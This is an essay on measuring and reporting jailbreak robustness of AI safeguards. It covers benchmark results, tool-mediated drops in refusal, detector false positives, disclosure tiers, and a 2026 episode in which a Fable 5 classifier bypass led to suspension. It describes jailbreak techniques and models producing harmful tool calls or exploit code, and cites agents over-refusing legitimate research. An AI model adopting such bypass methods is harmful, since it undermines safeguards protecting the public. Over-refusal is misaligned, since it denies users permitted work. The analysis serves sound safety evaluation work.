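A test in another language may produce no failure at all, even in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese, where many researchers expect safeguards to be weakest. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in such languages. Those 22 include the same models run at several settings, and 16 are versions of Grok. Across the Grok configurations, harmful requests succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in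 Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained little of this difference, since it appeared in only 2.2% of Grok's replies. The researchers also found severe mistranslations in the test prompts, so testers should have a native speaker check the wording before attributing a result to the filter.

### Tools and access to the weights

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, with and without tools, for work in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for violations such as retrieving protected patient data. Across the five models tested, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

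Command R had the lowest rate because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate from 63% to 39% on Qwen3-14B and from 25% to 3% on Gemma 3 27B.

The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so the wording changed along with the setting. The experiment therefore shows that chat refusals are a poor guide to what an agent will do, but it does not show whether the tools or the wording caused the difference.

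An attacker with access to a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks and found that current defences built into a model's safety training largely failed. A claim can reasonably exclude tampering if the weights stay on the developer's servers, but not if anybody can download them.

### False positives on realistic traffic

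A threshold set on curated instructions can block far too many real messages, as happened with the MTK detector. In the same November 2026 study, Tehabsim and colleagues found this problem in other designs too. They tested MTK, three other detectors that read a model's internal activity, and a filter for improbable text, each on four models. They used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless messages.

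On ToxicChat, the false-positive rate exceeded the 5% target for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The same was true on WildChat, another collection of real messages. With only 200 messages to set the threshold, chance alone could push the rate up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded 9% on ToxicChat. The highest rate was 30.4%.

Setting the thresholds on real messages brought most of the false-positive rates back close to 5%, but the detectors then missed more attacks. On Llama-2, the MTK detector caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families with the curated threshold, and 57.0% with the realistic one. Much of its apparent strength had come from a threshold that also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat messages.

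A 5% budget would still be too high for many products, since it means blocking one harmless message in 20. The researchers also set thresholds on real messages for a 1% budget. The four internal detectors then flagged between 0.4% and 2.0% of harmless messages, but none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Two hundred curated messages would be a poor basis for a 1% threshold, because the threshold would depend on the two or three messages that happened to score highest.

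These attacks were public and didn't adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Real traffic also varies between products. A detector for a coding assistant needs a threshold based on programmers' messages, and ToxicChat may not represent those any better than the curated instructions did.

### Whether a rate outside the boundary means anything

There is no limit to what falls outside a coverage claim, so nobody can draw a random sample from all possible attacks. A tester can also produce almost any success rate by choosing easy or hard attacks. Critics could reasonably conclude that success rates measured outside the claim are meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues find a related problem in red teaming generally, where many comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike tests.

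This is a good argument against publishing one figure for a filter's robustness outside its boundary. It is much weaker against a test that changes one named condition, because that condition defines what the rate describes. Testers can order such tests by distance, the number of conditions that differ from the claim. For Filter A, a test with one change might use messages of 4,000 words instead of 2,000, and a test with two changes might also use Portuguese. In the most distant tests, the filter would protect an agent that reads email and makes payments.

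In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) moved from chat to tool use in steps like these, keeping the harmful requests the same and adding one change at a time. The table shows the share of requests refused by three of the eight models they tested.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
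| System prompt encourages tool use, but there are no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to reply in words | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to act | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Llama's refusals fell from 94% in ordinary chat to 10% in the last condition, but a tester who compared only those two conditions would not learn why. The intermediate steps show that the system prompt had almost no effect, while visible tools and the instruction to act each had a large effect. The size of the drop when the tools appeared is less certain, because the scoring method also changed at that step from a judge model to a check for tool calls.

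Distance here is the number of changes, which doesn't measure how difficult a test is. The new system prompt and the visible tools each counted as one change but had very different effects. A filter could pass a test with two changes and fail one with a single change, just as a model can be safer in Bengali than in English.

Testing each change alone first makes a result with both changes easier to interpret. In the best-of-N study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two changes against LlamaGuard on Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating the plain request achieved 5 of 100 goals. Disguising it achieved 13, and varying its wording instead achieved 52. If the two effects simply added up, combining the changes would achieve 60 goals (5 + 8 + 47). The combination achieved 57, so the separate tests had already revealed nearly all of the danger. A result far above 60 would have suggested a weakness that only the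 combination exposes.

Each result supports a conclusion only about the step tested. If Filter A does as well with 4,000 words as with 2,000, its developer can extend the next version of the claim to 4,000 words, but the result doesn't show how the filter handles 8,000 words or Portuguese. If the filter fails at 4,000 words, customers know to reject or check messages longer than 2,000.

The tester still chooses which steps to try, and could choose the easy ones. This is harder to do if the steps come from a list of assumptions written before testing. The list should start with changes that any customer can make, such as sending a longer message or switching languages.

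## Reporting inside and outside results separately

After testing, a developer has success rates for attacks that the coverage claim includes and for attacks one or more steps beyond it. If someone sorts the attacks into these two groups after seeing which ones succeeded, they can make the rate inside the claim look almost as low as they like.

### Sorting attacks without seeing the results

Five rules prevent this:

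1. Publish the coverage claim, with its date, before the first test.
2. Show two people each attack and its settings, such as language and length, but not the model's reply. Each person independently sorts the attack as inside the claim, near the boundary (one condition differs from the claim) or far from it (two or more differ).
3. If the two people disagree or can't decide, put the attack in a separate class for unclear cases.
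4. Save the sorted list before anyone compares it with the results.
5. Never move a successful attack out of the inside class afterwards. If the claim's wording caused the problem, change it in the next version.

The sorters read the claim the same way as the two reviewers who checked its wording, and at least one of them should come from outside the company.

The last rule matters most. Suppose 600 attempts fall inside a claim limited to English, and 12 succeed, a rate of 2%. The developer notices that five of the successful attacks used slang, decides that slang isn't the English it had in mind, and removes those five. The rate falls to 7 in 595, or 1.2%, but only because the developer kept the failed attempts that also used slang. In total, 250 of the 600 attempts used slang, and removing all of them would leave 7 successes in 350 attempts, which is still 2%.

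Rechecking only some of the results can bias the figures, even when the recheck is honest. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's comparison of model safeguards, describes a case in which people labelled 600 answers as successful jailbreaks or not, and an automated judge disagreed with them on 84. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the judge's verdict or the original label, and changed 18 of them. This raised the agreement between people and judge from 86% to 89%. The recheck could not have lowered agreement, because nobody rechecked the 516 answers on which people and judge had agreed. A developer who suspects that some results were wrongly sorted as inside or outside a mitigation's limit should therefore keep the original figures and publish beside them a recheck of all the results, including the failures.

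### A sample report

Suppose the developer of a product called Filter C claims that at most 5% of covered attacks succeed and that the filter blocks at most 2% of harmless questions. The claim covers impersonation and persuasion attacks in typed English, with one attempt at each harmful goal. To test just outside this coverage, testers change one condition, for example by writing in Portuguese. To test further outside, they change at least two, for example by encoding a request written in Portuguese. They also send harmless messages in each of these forms.

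| Class | Attempts | Successes | Success rate (95% interval) | Harmless messages blocked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 600 | 12 | 2.0% (1.1–3.5%) | 6 of 1,000, or 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) |
| Near the boundary | 200 | 46 | 23.0% (17.7–29.3%) | 12 of 400, or 3.0% (1.7–5.2%) |
| Far from the boundary | 100 | 71 | 71.0% (61.5–79.0%) | 18 of 200, or 9.0% (5.8–13.8%) |
| Unclear | 20 | 12 | 60.0% (38.7–78.1%) | Not tested |

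The intervals use Wilson's formula, which Timm and colleagues also use and which works well for rates close to zero:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Together, the inside, near and far classes contain 129 successes in 900 attempts, or 14.3%. This pooled rate is seven times the rate inside the claim and a fifth of the rate far from it. Its interval, from 12.2% to 16.8%, is narrow and contains none of the three separate rates. Like Filter A's headline score, the pooled rate depends on the mix of attacks. With 200 far attempts instead of 100, and the same far success rate, it would have been 20%.

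The results inside the boundary support the developer's claim, because the whole interval for attacks lies below 5% and the whole interval for harmless questions lies below 2%. However, if all 20 unclear attempts belonged inside, the rate for attacks there would be 24 in 620, or 3.9%, with an interval from 2.6% to 5.7%, which extends above 5%. The developer should report both results and say that only the one without the unclear attempts supports the claim.

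Reused attack templates also widen the interval. If the 600 attempts came from 30 templates used 20 times each, and attempts sharing a template had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 207 independent attempts. The upper end of the inside interval would then be 5.0%, leaving no margin.

The intervals for the near and far classes apply only to the conditions the testers chose, so the report should list those conditions and give each its own row if it was tested enough times. A 23% rate near the boundary could combine Portuguese messages that succeed 40% of the time with long messages that succeed 6% of the time, and a customer would need to act on only one of these.

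Many readers will see only the abstract. Two sentences can carry the main results:

> Filter C's claim covers impersonation and persuasion in typed English, with one attempt per goal. The filter let through 2% of 600 attacks within that claim (95% interval 1.1–3.5%) and blocked 0.6% of harmless questions. Attacks succeeded 23% of the time when they differed from the claim in one condition (200 attacks) and 71% of the time when they differed in two or more (100 attacks).

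### MLCommons and the same request with and without an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test in October 2026 that states its limits at length. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how they sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then wrapped in jailbreaks. The requests cover eleven types of harm, with 24 requests for each. The main measure compares the two conditions:

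Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Unsafe answers rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Testing plain requests is useful because a model may answer a fifth of them without any jailbreak, and a reader who saw only the attack success rate would wrongly attribute those answers to the attack.

The benchmark covers only single messages of text from an attacker who can't see inside the model. Maple and colleagues list what they left out, including longer conversations, images, tools, attacks that adapt over several turns, and changes to the model's weights. They also dropped one of their twelve attacks because the automated judging was faulty. They excluded specialised advice, such as medical or legal, because their standard requires only a disclaimer there, and someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers.

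The average gap of 7.57 points has the same weakness as Filter C's 14.3%. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. The results also differ by harm:

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
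| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crime, but that protection weakened the most under attack. A developer who tested only plain requests would have thought it was the strongest of the eleven protections.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations but say they can't tell from their results which are correct. The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, in which case a more capable model might be less safe. The judge may have failed to understand disguised answers. Or the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, in which case they would also refuse harmless messages written in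 that form. All 264 requests were harmful, so the benchmark can't test this last explanation by measuring how often models refuse harmless requests. MLCommons may test separately in future whether a model refuses because of the jailbreak or because of the harm.

The judge's errors are a larger problem. On a set of 859 answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have scored about 38% on the benchmark. The overall rates were well below that, so the judge must have flagged a far smaller share of the safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because more of the benchmark answers were plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise,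 but consider the judge stable enough to rank models.

These are the benchmark's limits, and a mitigation's may differ. A developer may claim to stop attacks that MLCommons didn't test, or may exclude some that it did. For example, the benchmark includes encoded requests, which are outside Filter C's claim. MLCommons also classifies each attack under the dominant one of 17 mechanisms, which makes counts easy to reproduce. But an encoded request inside a role-play could then count as role-play, even though Filter C's claim excludes it. Anyone who uses benchmark results to check a claim has to re-sort the attacks by whether the claim covers them.

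### FAR.AI and the meaning of "none found"

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares the models that companies sell, with their filters running. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million jailbreaks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen, all of them static attacks. They excluded adaptive attacks because searching for them takes a lot of resources, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

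A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a given model and type of harm if it passed three rounds. It had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24 others, and then at least 75% of the full set of 72. A jailbreak could therefore be "universal" even if it worked for only one type of harm, such as explosives.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one at random |
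|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No jailbreak found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No jailbreak found |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could give only a lower limit on the cost. A more detailed estimate in the report shows why:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × (combinations tested / number that work) × correction for near-duplicates

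If none work, the formula divides by zero, so the researchers replace the zero with 3, as in the 3/n rule for a 95% limit after no successes. This gives a cost of more than $14,200 for each type of harm.

That limit depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on the models. If the researchers had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the limit would have doubled for the same models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 limit for biology, where the researchers also found no universal jailbreak. The test can't establish that all four models are equally secure in biology, although a reader who took the figure as a price might conclude that they are.

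The judge's errors may also partly explain the biology result. In a check against human labels, the judge missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks. If it missed answers at that rate in the main test, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. The rate must vary between jailbreaks, because the same procedure found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed some jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't change the ranking.

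Even with a perfect judge, many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. No successes in 1,000 random combinations supports an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share that work, which would still allow 300,000 working jailbreaks in a collection of 100 million. An attacker who adapts to the model might also find one with less effort than random search would take. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so he has little reason to interpret its results unfavorably.

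In the short description of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", but did not mention that the test excluded adaptive attacks. The full report more carefully describes the result as a sign of greater robustness against the common attacks tested, not a guarantee of security. That qualification takes one clause and would have fitted in the short description.

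### What developers are asked to report

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, comes close to asking for separate results. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, break down the results by category of biological risk, and report false positives on harmless prompts. It also recommends reporting how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is after a bypass. Finally, it recommends judging safeguards for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different protection on different platforms or for different customers.

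Tests of AI agents in biology support reporting both results by deployment and the false-positive rate. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work about as often as hazardous work, or more often, so a high refusal rate alone would not show that they had recognised any danger. The most common cause of refusals was a filter in the provider's API that acted before the agent began reasoning, so the same model could produce very different results behind a different filter.

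GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence into one rating, which could bring back the problem of the single number. The risk is smaller if each level specifies the type of attacker it is meant to stop, as GovAI proposes, and if developers also publish the separate results.

Developers already have a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which drew on consultation with 23 experts, sets out what a developer should disclose about these tests. A standard for tests of safeguards could follow the same approach and add the coverage claim and the sorting rules.

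The main official requirements come from the European Union. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, for example by requesting information or recalling a model. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code or using other appropriate methods.

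The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models that pose systemic risks. Developers who sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. They also agree to describe their safety mitigations and their limitations in a report to the Commission's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the risk management process applies before major decisions such as a new release or a significant update. It considers the chapter far stricter than current industry practice.

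A regulator can therefore expect something like the list of exclusions in a coverage claim. But a developer could describe limitations in general terms without giving a success rate for any attack the mitigation doesn't cover, and a report to a regulator doesn't necessarily reach customers.

### Whether publishing the boundary helps attackers

A developer who announces that a filter doesn't cover encoded text tells attackers what to try. This is the most serious objection to publishing results from outside the boundary. FAR.AI's figures show that such knowledge can help attackers. On Grok 4.5, random search found one universal jailbreak for every 16 combinations, while the experienced tester found one for every 1.3. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 56 and 2.2.

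Cryptographers have long agreed with Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secret designs tend to leak, and outsiders can't find mistakes in a design they can't see. The argument applies only partly to a guard classifier, which has no key. The owner of a stolen key can replace it in minutes, but a developer who learns that a classifier can't read encoded text may need weeks to retrain it.

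Keeping a weakness secret protects more when it would cost an attacker more to find it without help. Finding the weakness in Grok 4.5 cost about $58 using FAR.AI's tools, so hiding it would hardly delay a serious attacker. For Claude Fable 5, the cost may be many thousands of dollars, so a working jailbreak would be worth keeping secret. Publishing a tested prompt saves an attacker all of the work, while stating that encoded text is not covered saves only a few guesses. Customers need only the general statement to add other protection, and without it they would have to attack the product themselves to learn this.

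I would be wrong to treat all outside results alike, then.

 

Developers can instead match the level of detail to the reader, an approach known as tiered disclosure. For Filter C, it might look like this:

| Reader | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| The public | The claim, its main exclusions, the success rate and interval for each class, false positives and test dates |
| Customers and other affected developers | The conditions under which the filter fails, in enough detail to add protection |
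| Auditors and government testers | The prompts, replies, sorting records and test software |

MLCommons uses a version of this system. It publishes each model's grade and Resilience Gap, along with average results across all eight models for each type of harm and each type of attack. It withholds the prompts and the names of the attacks, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training on them. Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each disclosure by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

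They also withhold each model's results by type of harm, mainly because they can't yet give reliable margins of error. As a result, someone choosing between Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't see which is safer for weapons questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private but publishes such figures. In November 2026, for example, it reported that single attempts succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse.

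FAR.AI gave its unredacted report to the affected companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies tiered reporting to tests of biological risk.

Developers can also use tiers as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's reward programme for CBRN jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even resolved weaknesses without the company's consent, and that OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts and findings. They accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want developers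 to publish how they grade a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks already allows publication once the researcher and the company agree on the timing.

A deadline limits how long a developer can keep a weakness secret, but outsiders also need a way to check that the public figures match the private evidence. Maple and colleagues recommend independent review of stored records over a developer's own assurances. Outside access to their own benchmark has so far included a review of the attack software by an MLCommons member organisation, which is better than no review but not fully independent. For Filter C, an auditor could draw 50 attacks at random from the private records, classify each as inside or outside the published claim without seeing the results, and report how often the developer's classification was the same.

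## Responding when an attack succeeds outside the boundary

When testers report that attacks get past Filter C just outside its coverage, the developer and its customers still have to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. They can't settle this from the coverage claim, which only describes what the developer promised. In June 2026, a dispute over that question took Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models then available, offline for nearly three weeks.

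### Five possible responses

Suppose Filter C, whose claim covers only English, lets through 40% of harmful requests in Portuguese. Its developer has five options and can combine them.

The developer can extend the filter by training it on Portuguese attacks and harmless Portuguese messages. This fixes the weakness for every customer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But retraining takes time. It can also cause new weaknesses and false positives, so the developer has to repeat the other tests before adding Portuguese to the claim.

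Adding another layer may be quicker. Suppose the first guard classifier misses 40% of Portuguese attacks and a second misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 12% of attacks get past both (0.4 × 0.3). If the second misses only attacks that the first also misses, 30% still get through. A second classifier can also block more harmless messages. If one blocks 3% and the other 2%, together they could block up to 5%.

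Restricting access is the bluntest option. The developer could reject all Portuguese messages, or accept them only from customers whose identity it has checked. A ban stops every attack in Portuguese, including those nobody has invented yet, but shuts out everyone with a legitimate reason to use the language. Identity checks shut out fewer of these people, but an attacker with a stolen account can get past them.

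With monitoring, the developer stores conversations, searches them for misuse and closes accounts. Ordinary users notice little, and the records help the developer understand new attacks. But the developer has to keep private conversations that it could otherwise delete, and monitoring comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

Finally, the developer can accept the risk and correct the claim, so that customers know Portuguese isn't covered. This is reasonable if the harm is minor or an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. It is also the cheapest option for the developer, so they have a reason to play down the harm. Some risk will remain whatever the developer chooses. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, called mitigations for the most capable models "nascent" and documented their known limitations in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations*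 (2025).

### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers flagged a request, for example about hacking or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

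The arrangement works only as well as those safeguards do. In the security newsletter *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Tom Uren (2026) passes on a warning from his colleague James Wilson that a universal jailbreak would give anyone who could use Fable 5 all the abilities of Mythos 5.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's claim that it had tested the safeguards internally and through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said at launch that probably nobody could prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that narrower ones were to be expected.

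According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the model card (the safety document that came with the model) that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

The two statements can both be true. A jailbreak can work over many turns and still unlock only a few kinds of task, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But a reader who knew only about the 1,000 hours would probably have expected specialists to need much longer than a few days to get that far. Uren credits the 1,000 hours to the institute, which would make the claim much more impressive than crediting them to a bug bounty.

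A thousand hours is also a fairly weak test. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the 3/n rule for zero successes gives an upper limit of one per 333 hours. Ten people working full time would work that many hours in under a week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on 12 June, gave the total as thousands of hours, including tests by the US government and the UK institute. That would lower the limit, but the total combines hours from testers with very different skills.

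### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for apparent danger, and harmful requests score at least 0.6. Without a margin, the developer would block every request that scores 0.6 or more. With a margin, it blocks every request that scores 0.3 or more. If an attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 0.2, a harmful request that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.5, so it would get past the first classifier but not the second. With the margin, the wording mostly lets through requests that used to score between 0.3 and 0.5, which were probably harmless. The drawback is that the developer also blocks every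 harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the safety margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but reaches only the margin or, sometimes, behaviour whose purpose is ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic usually rates these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can't do much else with them. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

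After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
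| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The list also has exclusions, such as fraud without malware and cheating in games. Other classifiers handle some of these.

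This list is close to the harms section of a coverage claim, and it would have been more useful at launch. Without it, an outsider who gets past the classifier can't tell whether the request fell within the safety margin or was something Anthropic most wants to stop. Developers who use a safety margin should therefore publish both what the classifier tends to block and the smaller set of things it is meant to stop.

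### From Amazon's report to the suspension

SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 soon after its release. The report that mattered came from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

Uren, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the possibility of jailbreaks with US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on 11 June. At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a directive under export control law, which limits foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

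The public knows Amazon's findings mainly through Anthropic's descriptions, which changed somewhat. On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws, all already known. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

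The exploit affects whether the attack counts as outside the boundary. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use on Anthropic's list, so letting it through breaks no promise. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use, and Anthropic says it blocks their automatic generation. The list makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Anthropic nevertheless called the whole bypass a borderline case and put every jailbreak reported by 30 June in the minor category. A stricter reader could count the exploit as a small failure inside the boundary. Two independent sorters might well disagree about it, which would put it in the unclear class.

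Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These results strongly support that argument for the outputs in Amazon's report. But Anthropic doesn't say how many hints or attempts the other models had. It also doesn't describe any attempt to use the same technique on Fable 5 to find harder flaws, so the bypass may still work for those.

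CNAS quotes the administration as calling Amazon a "highly credible trusted partner". It also reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to Uren, an official told Axios that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to delay the release and that Anthropic had declined.

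There is a reasonable case for acting fast on such a report. A government can lift a suspension after two weeks, but it can't undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power company. When someone finds a bypass within three days of release, others may soon find it too. On 12 June, officials had a warning from a capable company, while most of the evidence that the bypass was harmless came from the developer whose product was at stake.

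The directive was still a poor fit for the danger. It was based on nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. It also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were Fable 5's, and approved users of Mythos 5 already had most of the abilities those safeguards restrict. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems as a result. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company couldn't tell what would satisfy the government.

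Uren criticises both the government and Anthropic. Uren thinks formal assessments of new models and their safeguards would be better than phone calls from Amazon's chief executive, but also argues that Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns and should have agreed to reassess its safeguards. Agreeing would have been sensible if the reassessment had taken a few days, since the suspension was far more disruptive. Agreeing every time is less attractive as a general rule, because it gives officials control over releases without any published standard for using that control.

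CNAS puts more weight on the lack of an established process. It says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model, and that the model went offline before anyone had determined how severe the jailbreak was. It wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from several developers. The main weakness in Anthropic's evidence was that Anthropic had gathered it itself, and testing by these agencies would have addressed that.

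### A classifier that blocks 99% of one technique

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the evidence. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic extended the mitigation by training a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says this classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

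The 99% result falls inside the boundary, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop this technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles the same request under a different pretext or split into several parts. Guard classifiers in the rapid-response study by Peng and colleagues did worse on altered versions of a jailbreak than on familiar versions, so Anthropic should also publish a figure for variations it kept out of training.

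Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99% either, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The company reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This outside support is useful, but it doesn't give readers a measured rate.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker who triggers the new classifier may therefore still get the help described in Amazon's report. This doesn't matter if Anthropic is right that the help was harmless. But then the classifier does little to prevent the reported outputs, and its value depends on whether it stops variations that would reach abilities Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic has published no figure for those variations.

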